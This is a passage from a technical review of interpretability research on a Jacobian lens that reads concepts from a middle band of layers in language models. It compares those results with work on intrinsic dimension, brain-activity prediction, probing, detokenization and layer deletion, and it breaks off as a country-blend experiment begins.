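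Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, since several related words may together represent one. To measure capacity in ideas, the researchers gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer from L38 to L92.

With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were present in the band at any comma. The number did not grow as the list went on, because each new word displaced an older one. When the researchers repeated the count at L79 alone, they found one or two. Different layers hold different words, so a researcher who reads only one layer will miss most of them.

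Lists from a single category gave a very different result. After only the word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items of such a list, nearly all 80 words of the category appeared somewhere in the band, including words the model had not yet read and so could not be remembering. The researchers conclude that the model represents the category, and that the lens shows this as many words belonging to it. Finding "whale" in the readout is therefore poor evidence that the list contained that word.

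When the category changed, the old category's words quickly disappeared from the readout. One list had eight animals followed by eight colours, and after a single colour the readout was mostly colour words. In lists with four blocks of 20 words, each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Within a block, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so reading more tokens was not enough to remove them.

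How much the middle band can hold also depends on what the model is doing with a concept. In another experiment, researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on two other things. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both often appeared at the same token. At tokens where one was in the top ten, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the figure was 9%, against an expected 29%. In one example, the fruit appeared at the token "ook" (in "crookedly") and the answer at "on". The model still managed both tasks on most trials, but the answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the arithmetic was the only extra task.

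### Concept, output and bookkeeping features

SAE features offer another way to estimate how much of the model's content the J-space covers. Because a feature is a fixed direction, the lens can score it against the vocabulary just as it scores an activation. The excess kurtosis of those scores is the feature's lens-kurtosis. It is high when the direction aligns closely with a few J-lens vectors and low when the direction is spread over many.

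Concept features have high lens-kurtosis. One feature in Sonnet 4.5, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", scores 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features. Its top lens tokens, "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit", are all forms of one word. It activates on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the idea of a limit is relevant but the model is not about to write the word.

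Output features also have high lens-kurtosis, but for a different reason. They activate just before the model produces a particular token and make that token more likely. Lens-kurtosis alone can't distinguish them from concept features, so the researchers looked at the text where each feature was most active. They classed a feature as an output feature if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens more than 10% of the time.

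Bookkeeping features have low lens-kurtosis. For example, one tracks the loop variable in a `for` loop that counts down, and another marks section headers in academic papers. Both have a lens-kurtosis of 0.3, and their top lens tokens are unrelated to what they track. The model needs this kind of information to process code and formatted text, but there is no obvious reason for the output to mention it.

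Most SAE features have low lens-kurtosis, so a random sample from a middle layer will mostly contain features that can't be named with the lens. The share above the researchers' threshold starts to rise where the band begins and, with output features removed, peaks at about 15% of the dictionary. That figure depends on the threshold and on how cleanly SAE features divide up the model's representations. High-kurtosis features activate more strongly than average but less often, at least in the second half of the band.

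### The order of steps within the band

An arithmetic example shows that the band has an internal order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires the model to compute 21, then 42, then 49. They tracked the rank of each number in the readout at the final token.

All three numbers are absent through roughly the first third of the network and rise in rank together through the early part of the band. They separate at about L71, where 21 ranks first. About eight points later 42 replaces it, and 49 ranks first only in the final layers, which matches the order of the calculation.

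The researchers also checked that these depths reflect the calculation and not just the lens. In each test, they changed one number at one layer. For each possible value of the first sum, they averaged the model's activations over many prompts in which the sum had that value. To replace 21 with 30, for example, they would subtract the average for 21, add the average for 30, and see whether the output moved from 49 towards 67, which is 30 × 2 + 7.

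Changing 21 flipped the answer at about L71 and had no effect much earlier or later. Changing 42 flipped it at about L79, and changing 49 did so in the last few layers. This test does not use J-lens vectors, and it gives the same depths as the readout. In this prompt, L85 is too late to look for 21, even though it is well inside the band.

The same calculation in Sonnet 4.5 shows that not every step appears in the readout. The researchers built an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each active J-lens vector influences those in later layers. It contained 21, 42 and 49 in the right order, along with an unexpected word, "doubled". The model seemed to combine "times" and "2" into a single operation. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

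When the researchers also replaced the direction for 42 with the one for 63, the model's top answer became 70 (63 + 7). When they replaced the direction for 21 instead, it became 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If these directions simply pushed the model towards saying a number, both replacements should have had the same effect.

The first addition was harder to trace. Its result, 21, appeared already computed, with no visible contribution from 4, and swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the model adds those numbers outside the J-space. Most of the influence in the graph also ran through parts of the activation that the lens can't label. The readout can therefore locate the results of some steps within the band without showing how the model computed them.

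### Finding the band in another model

The boundaries L38 and L92 apply to Sonnet 4.5. For a different model they are at best a first guess, and computing the same statistics on that model can show where its band lies.

The work starts with a lens for that model, and many public models already have one. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers readouts for 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families, and a *jacobian lens* folder on Hugging Face holds lenses to download. Another collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, covers models from Qwen 3.5 4B up to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters. Each lens in that collection was fitted on 25 prompts, skipping the first four positions of each prompt, with the penultimate layer as the target. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation, fitted lenses to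 models of up to 9 billion parameters on a laptop with 64 GB of memory.

A new implementation needs checking, because a faulty lens can still produce plausible words. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, written by a beginner, reports two checks. Replacing the average Jacobian with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens's output, as expected. Nudging the network's activations slightly produced changes that matched the computed derivative, with a largest relative error below one part in a million. This accuracy required double-precision arithmetic, because the large activations in GPT-2's late layers swamped the signal at lower precision.

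Layer numbering is another source of error. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* warn that "layer ℓ" means the residual stream as it leaves block ℓ. Their author matched the conventions incorrectly four times. Each attempt gave plausible numbers, and the author found the mistakes only by comparing the results with a published lens. In a 32-layer model, miscounting by one layer moves an edge of the band by about three percentage points of depth.

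The next step is to compute the five statistics at every layer, since sampling is what made Sonnet 4.5's boundaries look too sharp. CKA seems to call for comparing every pair of tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has about 200,000 entries, but as *an exploration of the j lens* notes, the computation is much easier if the Jacobian and the unembedding stay separate. The comparison between two layers then reduces to

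$$X_a^\top X_b = J_a^\top G\,J_b, \qquad G = W_U^\top C\,W_U,$$

where *C* subtracts the average row. *G* has only as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions, and it is the same for every pair of layers. The eigenvalues of $J_a^\top G J_a$ also give the variances needed for the effective dimension. Any learned factors in the final normalisation belong in $W_U$, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains.

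The other three statistics need readouts on ordinary text, preferably text that was not used to fit the lens. The early edge is where kurtosis, persistence and effective dimension rise together. The late edge is where next-token accuracy jumps and persistence falls. Occupancy is another check on the early edge. A few prompts with known intermediate steps can show whether the readouts between the two edges make sense.

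Small models have few layers past the late edge. Qwen 3.5 4B has 32 layers, so L92 falls at about layer 28 or 29, counting from zero. With the penultimate layer as the target, the lens stops at layer 30, where the Jacobian is the identity and the readout is the logit lens. That leaves one or two layers after L92, too few to establish a separate late region. The curves may also change gradually, or at different depths from one another. In that case the edge is a range of layers, and a single layer number would be more precise than the measurements allow.

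## What other methods and other models show about depth

The statistics that mark the middle band all come from one lens, and the layer numbers come from one model. Other researchers have looked for abstract content by measuring the geometry of each layer's activations, testing how well each layer predicts human brain activity, tracking how attention heads interact, and training probes on tasks of varying difficulty. Most find a peak in the middle layers.

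That alone is weak support for the band. L38 to L92 covers 54% of the network, so a peak at a random depth would fall inside it more often than not. The more important questions are where exactly the peaks lie, how far they move between models, and whether any method besides the J-lens also finds edges.

### Intrinsic dimension

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) studied six open language models, three from the OPT family (125 million to 13 billion parameters) and three from the Pythia family (160 million to 6.9 billion). They ran each model on 10,000 random 20-word passages and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of these vectors at every layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary, including along curves. For example, points along a coiled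 wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the coil occupies three dimensions.

The estimate relies on distances between neighbouring points. If points fill a *d*-dimensional surface evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance *r* grows in proportion to $r^d$. Going from the nearest *k* neighbours to the nearest 2*k* therefore multiplies the distance by about $2^{1/d}$, which gives

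$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}.$$

The dimension is about 2 if the distance grows by 41%, and about 10 if it grows by 7%. The researchers fit the whole distribution of these ratios instead of using a single one.

Intrinsic dimension is calculated without a lens. It describes the model's activations on ordinary text, whereas the effective dimension in the previous section described the spread of the J-lens vectors.

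In all six models, intrinsic dimension peaked at an intermediate layer, such as layer 15 of 24 in OPT 1.3B and layer 13 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B. To find out what the models represent there, the researchers trained linear probes on sentences. Some tasks required only surface information, such as sentence length or whether a given word appeared. Harder tasks included detecting that two clauses had been swapped or that a random noun had replaced the original. Probes for the harder tasks did best near the dimension peak, while accuracy on the surface tasks showed no such pattern.

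The peak also depends on training, not on architecture alone. In versions of Pythia 6.9B saved at different stages of training, the peak emerged gradually and shifted before settling at layer 13.

Still, giving the peak as a single layer makes it look sharper than it is. Doubling the number of neighbours used to estimate dimension moved the peak in Pythia 410M from layer 12 to layer 16, or from 50% to 67% of the way through the model. The curve is nearly flat over those layers. The participation ratio, a linear measure of dimension, had no middle peak in Pythia 6.9B and generally rose with depth.

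### Predicting brain activity

Cheng and colleagues wanted to explain why intermediate layers predict brain activity better than the last layer does. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, and gave the language models the same stories as text. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the signal in each of about 90,000 small volumes of each person's brain. They scored each map by the correlation between predicted and measured activity on stories not used in the fit. They did the same with recordings from electrodes on the brains of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast.

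In every language model except the largest, OPT 13B, the layers that best predicted brain activity were within two layers of the peak in intrinsic dimension. In OPT 13B, the best layer for fMRI was four layers after the peak. Across the layers of all six models, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for the electrodes.

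Cheng and colleagues found that brain prediction peaked before the last layer, while next-token prediction, measured with a map like the tuned lens, improved steadily and was always best at the last layer. Some neuroscientists think that language models resemble brains because both learn by predicting what comes next, but if that explained the differences between layers, the last layer should predict the brain best. Cheng and colleagues then used intrinsic dimension and next-token prediction together in a regression to explain brain prediction. For fMRI, a rise of one standard deviation in intrinsic dimension went with a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in brain prediction, and next-token prediction had no effect. For the electrodes, both had an effect, but the effect of intrinsic dimension was about four times as large.

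High intrinsic dimension alone doesn't make a layer good at predicting brain activity. The researchers generated random features for the same stories, whose intrinsic dimensions were higher than those of the models' best layers. These features reached an average correlation of only about 0.04 with fMRI activity, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a side effect of the rich language features a model learns, some of which also help predict brain activity.

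The finding fits the wider literature. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they support an advantage for intermediate layers. However, the studies are not independent tests. Twenty-two use the same general approach of predicting brain activity from a model's activations, five share one dataset, and one is an earlier paper by Antonello and Cheng on OPT and Pythia models.

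López-Cardona and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same shape. They found that larger models no longer matched the brain better after controlling for the number of dimensions in the vectors. This is a serious problem for comparisons between models of different sizes, but less of one for comparisons between layers, because every residual-stream vector in a model has the same number of dimensions.

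Brain prediction is still a form of decoding, so it has the same limits as a probe.

### A peak in one study, a dip in another

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures intrinsic dimension in newer models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families and finds that it drops in the middle layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) cites other work that describes a "compression valley" at about the same depth.

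The two groups interpret their opposite results similarly. Cheng and colleagues take high dimension as a sign that the model has built many abstract features, while Zhang and colleagues take low dimension as a sign that the model has reduced the input to a compact rule.

The difference may come from the data. Cheng and colleagues used thousands of unrelated passages. Zhang and colleagues used 50 school maths problems and at most 30 generated tokens for each, which gives no more than 1,500 vectors, many of them from the same solution. A layer could represent many features across all kinds of text but vary in only a few of them while the model does arithmetic. The two groups also used different estimators, which could explain the difference too. Deciding between these explanations would require running both kinds of text through the same model with the same estimator.

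Until someone does that, intrinsic dimension is poor evidence that a layer is abstract, since researchers have treated both a peak and a dip as signs of abstraction. It is better evidence that the representation changes somewhere inside the network. Finding out what the layers represent there requires probes and interventions.

### Synergy and abstract rules

Zhang and colleagues also looked for components that combine information. Two sources carry redundant information about something if either one alone reveals it, and synergistic information if you need both. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but knowing both lets you work it out.

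Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had already applied this kind of analysis to language models in *A brain-like synergistic core in LLMs drives behaviour and learning* (2026). Zhang and colleagues adapted it to attention heads. They had each model answer ten maths questions and recorded the size of every head's output at each generated token. For each pair of heads, they estimated how well the current sizes predict the next ones. They then split the information that persists between tokens into synergy, which is available only from the two heads together, and redundancy, which is available from either head alone. A head's score is its average synergy with all other heads minus its average redundancy with them.

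In Qwen3-8B, high-scoring heads clustered in the middle layers, and low-scoring heads were more common near both ends. Other models fit this pattern less neatly. The high-scoring region came earlier in Qwen3-4B and was wider in Qwen3-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, high-scoring and low-scoring heads alternated through the intermediate layers, and in Gemma 3 12B the pattern was broad and noisy. When the researchers scored only the MLP blocks of Qwen3-8B, the scores changed gradually with depth and showed no sharp middle region.

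Zhang and colleagues treat all of these as the same organisation because they require only that the region lie away from the outermost layers. That claim is much looser than claiming a band with two measured edges, and few results would count against it.

They also disabled heads in Gemma 3 12B, except those in the first and last layers. Accuracy on maths problems fell most when they disabled the highest-scoring heads first, and least when they disabled the lowest-scoring heads first. High-scoring heads tend to lie in the middle layers, so the result might mean only that middle-layer heads matter more, regardless of their synergy. The scores also can't show what information the heads combine, because they reduce each head's output to one number per token.

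The evidence from abstract rules is more direct. The researchers wrote word sequences that followed one of six patterns, such as ABBA, using two non-overlapping sets of words. "Cat dog dog cat" follows ABBA in one set, and "oil pig pig oil" follows it in the other. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to identify the pattern from what that layer added to the residual stream at the final position. They trained the probe on one set of words and tested it on the other, so it could not succeed by recognising particular words.

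The probe did best in the middle layers. A second probe, trained to identify the last visible word, did worse at about the same depth. These results suggest that the middle layers add information about relations between words more than about the words themselves.

The last three words of the prompt narrow the six patterns to two. For example, AAB can only become AABA or AABB. A probe using only these words would be right half the time, compared with one time in six for guessing. So only accuracy above 50% is evidence that a layer adds a rule the model inferred from the complete examples.

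The researchers also used CKA to compare how each layer arranges the same patterns in the two sets of words. The similarity again rose in the middle layers, but the sequences in that test had either three or four words, so part of the similarity could reflect length. The probe does not have this problem because all of its patterns had four words.

### Harder tasks and a second peak

The best layer for a probe depends on what the probe has to find. Work by Jin and colleagues on "concept depth", cited by Batra and colleagues, found that shallow layers are enough for simple tasks but more complex abstractions require deeper ones.

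One researcher, who had not released the code, measured this effect by layer in informal probing experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. The researcher trained classifiers on very short texts. Properties of a single object, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to decode at layers 2 to 7. Relations between two items, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, peaked at layers 8 to 12. Analogies between two pairs, such as seed to tree and egg to chicken, peaked at layers 10 to 15. In the strictest analogy test, the researcher reversed one pair so that the classifier had to use all four items.

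This evidence suggests that the edge of a "concept" region depends on which concepts are being decoded. The concept of edibility, for example, is most decodable in the first quarter of the network.

Larger models complicate the picture further. In Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies were easy to decode at layers 12 to 16, harder for several layers after that, and easy again at layers 25 to 33. The two peaks were clearest in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Qwen 2.5 72B, another model with 80 layers, also had two peaks. DeepSeek V2.5 did not, although it has 236 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern. (It also has a different design, in which each token uses only part of the network.)

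The researcher then put about 100 words of filler after the items, and classifiers could still recover information about the items at the last word of the filler. In Llama 3.3 70B, this worked best around layer 35 of the residual stream, and it improved over the same layers where the short-text results dipped between their peaks. This may be because the model first works out the meaning of a phrase and then relates it to the wider text, or because it uses the wider text to revise its first reading of the phrase. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

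If there really are two such stages, a single middle band is too simple a description of models like these. Layers 12 to 16 are also only 15% to 20% of the way through the model, a depth at which the J-lens readouts in Sonnet 4.5 are close to noise.

Because information is scattered across layers, Batra and colleagues select several layers for a task. They fit a probe to each layer and score the layer on how well the probe performs and how evenly the activations' variance is spread across dimensions. They choose the layer with the best score, remove what it already explains from the other layers, and look for the layer that then adds most to the prediction. They repeat this until they have as many layers as they want. In their tests on image and language models, the final layer alone was rarely the best choice.

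### Where the peaks fall

The table gives each peak as a percentage of the model's layers. Where a cell lists three percentages, they are in order of model size. Counting layers from zero instead of one would move a peak by about 8 percentage points in a 12-layer model and about 1 in an 80-layer model.

| Measure | Source | Models | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Cheng and colleagues | OPT 125M, 1.3B, 13B | 75%, 63%, 63% |
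| Intrinsic dimension | Cheng and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 410M, 6.9B | 33%, 50%, 41% |
| fMRI prediction | Cheng and colleagues | OPT 125M, 1.3B, 13B | 67%, 71%, 73% |
| fMRI prediction | Cheng and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 410M, 6.9B | 33%, 50%, 44% |
| Electrode prediction | Cheng and colleagues | OPT 125M, 1.3B, 13B | 75%, 63%, 60% |
| Electrode prediction | Cheng and colleagues | Pythia 160M, 410M, 6.9B | 50%, 46%, 34% |
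| Properties of one object | Informal probing | Llama 3.2 3B | 7–25% |
| Relations between two items | Informal probing | Llama 3.2 3B | 29–43% |
| Analogies between two pairs | Informal probing | Llama 3.2 3B | 36–54% |
| Relations and analogies | Informal probing | Llama 3.3 70B | 15–20% and 31–41% |
| Items followed by filler | Informal probing | Llama 3.3 70B | about 44% |
| Rules shared by two vocabularies | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 | Middle layers, varying by model |
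| High-synergy heads | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 | Middle layers, varying by model |

Of the 18 peaks for OPT and Pythia, 15 fall between L38 and L92. The other three are in Pythia models, at 33% or 34%. The peaks vary more with model family than with the number of parameters. Every OPT peak is at 60% or later and every Pythia peak is at 50% or earlier, although the researchers used the same methods, texts and brain recordings for both. Within each family, the peaks don't move consistently earlier or later as models get larger. In OPT, for example, the peak for fMRI prediction is later in larger models, while the peak for electrode prediction is earlier.

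These measures give little support for either edge in particular. Several peaks are close to L38, but they don't mark an onset there, because whatever peaks at 35% must have started to rise earlier. None of the listed peaks is later than 75%, so they can't show whether anything changes at L92.

Cheng and colleagues instead divide the network at the dimension peak. On their account, the layers up to the peak build abstract features, and the layers after it turn those features into a prediction of the next token. This second phase would begin in the middle of the network, whereas the late layers of Sonnet 4.5 are only the last tenth. The two descriptions are compatible if the change is gradual, and in Sonnet 4.5 the lens's next-token accuracy does climb slowly through the band before it jumps near the end. Stopping the search for concepts soon after the dimension peak would still be too early.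 In the arithmetic example from Opus 4.5, the intermediate result 42 ranked first at about L79.

### Why a probe can peak outside the band

A peak outside the band doesn't necessarily contradict it, partly because probes measure different things. Zhang and colleagues probed what each layer adds to the residual stream, so their peak shows where the model writes the information. The information can stay in the stream long after that layer, and later layers can use it.

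Probes can also find information that the J-lens doesn't show, such as verb tense in Sonnet 4.5. The early peak in Llama 3.3 70B could likewise come from information about relations that the model can't yet put into words. Applying both a probe and a J-lens to the same layers of the same model, with the same prompts, could test this.

A probe's accuracy can also fall while the concept stays in place. Suppose a concept is present half the time, and its presence shifts the activation along the probe's direction by an amount δ. If everything else in the activation adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ along that direction, the best possible accuracy is

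$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 4 and σ = 1, the probe is right 97.7% of the time. If later layers add other content that doubles σ, accuracy drops to 84.1%, even though the concept contributes exactly as much as before. A neuron that combines this direction with others might still cancel some of the noise and read the concept well.

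The depth of the peak also depends on the choice of token. In the informal experiments, the same facts peaked at one depth at the last word of a short phrase and at another after 100 words of filler. The J-lens statistics average over many positions in ordinary text, so there is no reason to expect them to match a peak at one chosen word.

### The Jacobian lens on open models

Replicating the J-lens on other models tests the band more directly than probes do. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) responded to the research at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the outside review discussed earlier, which had mixed results on Qwen 3.6 27B.

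In the spider example in *J-Space*, which uses the smaller model Gemma 3 4B, "spiders" first appeared in the J-lens readout 62% of the way through the model. "Legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25, or 74%. With the logit lens, "eight" appeared only at layer 29, or 85%. This is the order one would expect if the model worked out the animal first, then its body parts, then their number.

All of these depths lie between L38 and L92, but "spiders" appears well after L38. The model may need that many layers to identify the animal, while other concepts are readable earlier, so the late appearance doesn't show that the band starts later in Gemma. Finding the band's edges would require the full set of lens statistics. Others can compute these because the public lens for this model comes with the settings used to fit it on 616 Wikipedia passages.

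The clearest failure is still on GPT-2, which is a reason to doubt that the lens works equally well in every model. But this failure doesn't show whether GPT-2 has a middle band.

Dehaene and Naccache propose a test of the early edge that would not depend on text alone. In the human brain, a stimulus just strong enough to reach awareness sets off a sudden, widespread response, while the response to a slightly weaker stimulus fades. They suggest showing the same picture at different levels of contrast to a model that accepts images. If the band works like the brain's workspace, activity in the early layers should rise steadily with contrast, while the concept should switch on abruptly in the J-space. At the threshold, the concept should be clearly present in some runs and clearly absent in others, with little in between.

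Dehaene and Naccache note that Anthropic's later experiments with ambiguous inputs point to a sudden, all-or-nothing entry of a concept, because the early layers represent the ambiguity and later ones settle on one reading. They still don't consider this fully demonstrated. They wrote their commentary while Anthropic was still revising the research, partly in response to their questions, and it offers an outside interpretation of Anthropic's measurements without adding new ones. Another group could run the contrast test on an open model that accepts images and check whether the switch happens at the same depth as the rise in the lens statistics.

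## What early layers do, and why concepts are hard to find there

Each vector starts with no information about the surrounding text, so attention has to add it. An attention head can copy only what earlier positions already hold. The first layer's heads can copy single tokens, the second layer's heads can copy what the first layer computed from them, and so on. A concept that takes several such steps, such as the planet a riddle describes, can't exist at any position until enough layers have run.

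This sets a minimum of a few layers, but it doesn't explain why J-lens readouts in Sonnet 4.5 are close to noise for about a third of the network. Either those layers do work that produces no readable concepts, or they contain concepts that the lens misses.

### Joining word pieces into words

Some of the work of early layers is to rejoin words that the tokenizer split. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian", and they called this rejoining detokenization. Kamoda and colleagues (2025) describe this finding in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* and note that models also build representations of names such as "Beats Music" in their early layers.

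In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor", and forced a split into "po" and "or". Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector the model produces for the whole word. High similarity means the model has put the word back together. Similarity also predicts the model's output. Among the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's next-token prediction matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth with the lowest.

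To find out which components do this, they built pairs of split words that share a piece. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91), but "error" badly from "err" and "or" (0.48). Since both words end in "or", any difference there must come from the first piece, and only attention can bring it there. Using a method called activation patching, they ran the model on "err" and "or" but replaced one component's output at "or" with its output from the "poor" run. They then measured how far the final vector moved towards "poor".

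Attention in Layer 1, the second layer when counting from zero, had the largest effect. Across 6,409 pairs, patching it closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and the run that supplied the patch, raising similarity from about 0.43 to 0.71. For ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is nothing to join, the same patch closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

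The results reversed for pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od". Patching attention then closed 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings over information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. Three heads account for most of attention's effect, and the vectors they write barely resemble the whole word's embedding (average cosine similarity 0.053), so even a perfect lens would find almost no trace of "poor" in them.

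In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) describe the result as a "soft" inner lexicon, in which the model forms a word by combining several vectors and may store it in more than one layer. They also cite evidence that once the model has joined a word's pieces, the word's last position "forgets" the earlier ones. An early layer can therefore lose information about the exact tokens while gaining information about the word.

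Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. In Llama 2 7B, removing an MLP block's output had little effect after Layer 3, about an eighth of the way through the model. If Sonnet 4.5 is similar, joining word pieces takes up only some of the layers before L38.

### Local context, position and syntax

Attention in early layers is mostly local. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of each layer's attention goes to the previous five tokens, and found that the amount is higher in early layers than in later ones. In the first few layers, attention also adds more to the residual stream than the MLP blocks do. One early head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token, and attends most strongly to the first. It doesn't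 show this pattern when the last four tokens are not a single word.

An attention head that joins neighbouring word pieces has to identify the token just before the current one. Many models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which build the distance between two tokens into every comparison of a query with a key. In Busigin and Pinter's sample, these models joined word pieces over one to five layers, while models that add a learned position vector to each embedding took five to ten. The researchers conclude that position encoding, rather than model size, determines how many layers this takes, though these model families also differ in other ways.

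Transformers seem to process grammar before meaning. Lad and colleagues cite several studies in which features shift from shallow syntax to richer semantics as depth increases. Syntax helps a model predict text, but the model rarely has to output a word that names it. In Sonnet 4.5, for example, a probe could decode verb tense, although "past" ranked low in the lens readout. Early layers could therefore process a lot of syntax without producing anything that a word-based lens would show.

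### What deleting and swapping layers shows

Lad and colleagues also tested how much each layer matters. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, and compared the outputs with those of the unedited models on a million tokens of text. Except when the edits involved the first or last layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without any retraining. Models with more layers were more robust.

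The residual stream helps to explain this. If two neighbouring layers add $f_1$ and $f_2$, the normal result is

$$h + f_1(h) + f_2\big(h + f_1(h)\big).$$

Swapping them gives $h + f_2(h) + f_1(h + f_2(h))$. If each layer's addition is small enough to barely change what the other computes, both orders give approximately $h + f_1(h) + f_2(h)$. Deleting the first of the two layers leaves $h + f_2(h)$, which loses one contribution but keeps everything that earlier layers wrote. In the experiments, swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them, as this suggests.

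Deleting the first layer, however, or swapping it with the second, made the models' predictions very uncertain and spread them over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding than like a normal layer. Without it, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training. Belrose and colleagues had already found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other caused a nearly imperceptible loss. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia, but much less so in GPT-2.

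From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

1. Detokenization turns tokens into words and entities using nearby context.
2. Feature engineering builds up more abstract features, with little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling, from about the halfway point, turns those features into candidate next tokens, with many neurons contributing.
4. Residual sharpening, in the last few layers, removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

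They called this a hypothesis and cautioned that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may progress differently. The later measurements on Sonnet 4.5 support the general order, but the boundaries fall in different places. The middle band runs from somewhere in the second stage through most of the third, and the four stages don't predict an edge at L38. Wes Gurnee worked on both studies, so they are not entirely independent.

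Deleting layers is also a poor way to find where concepts are. Removing the first layer did the most damage, yet its input represents only individual tokens. A middle layer can contribute to a concept's representation and still be removed with little damage, because other layers write similar information or because the concept is already in the residual stream.

### How the lenses fail

All three lenses give poor readouts before L38, but for different reasons. The logit lens reads early vectors as if they were final ones, which they are not. The J-lens is supposed to correct for that, but its average Jacobian reduces the early layers to a small subspace. A matrix like this is close to a sum of a few terms,

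$$J_\ell \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i\,b_i^\top,$$

where *r* is much smaller than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Before the normalisation, the score of a token with unembedding vector $u_w$ is then

$$u_w \cdot J_\ell h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} (u_w \cdot a_i)(b_i \cdot h).$$

The activation *h* affects the scores only through *r* numbers, the products $b_i \cdot h$. When *r* = 1, the vocabulary has only two possible rankings, one the reverse of the other. The lens would then give the same list for a passage about France and a passage about bananas whenever $b_1 \cdot h$ had the same sign for both. The early layers of Sonnet 4.5 are not that extreme, but a small *r* still limits how well the lens can distinguish concepts.

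Averaging could produce such a collapse even if every individual Jacobian were informative. For example, strengthening the direction for the piece "or" might help the model build "poor" after "po" and "error" after "err". Averaged over thousands of contexts, these effects would not favour any one word. By the middle of the network, the model has identified the word, so the same direction has a more consistent effect.

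The tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens at these depths, but, as mentioned earlier, only because of its bias. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's from L0 to L33, which means that its learned matrix *A* does almost nothing there. Leaving out the normalisation, its scores are then

$$W_U(Ah + b) \approx W_U h + W_U b.$$

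The second term is the same for every input. Removing the bias *b* made the two lenses' readouts nearly identical at these depths. The bias improves the prediction the way knowing the average July temperature improves a forecast for a particular day in July. Someone who judged the tuned lens only by its prediction score would credit the early layers with information that is stored in the lens.

So none of these lenses alone can show whether the early layers hold concepts, which is why Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use one.

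### A blend of two countries

They gave Sonnet 4.5 ordinary sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", but filled the blank with a mixture of two countries. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings of the two names, the model received

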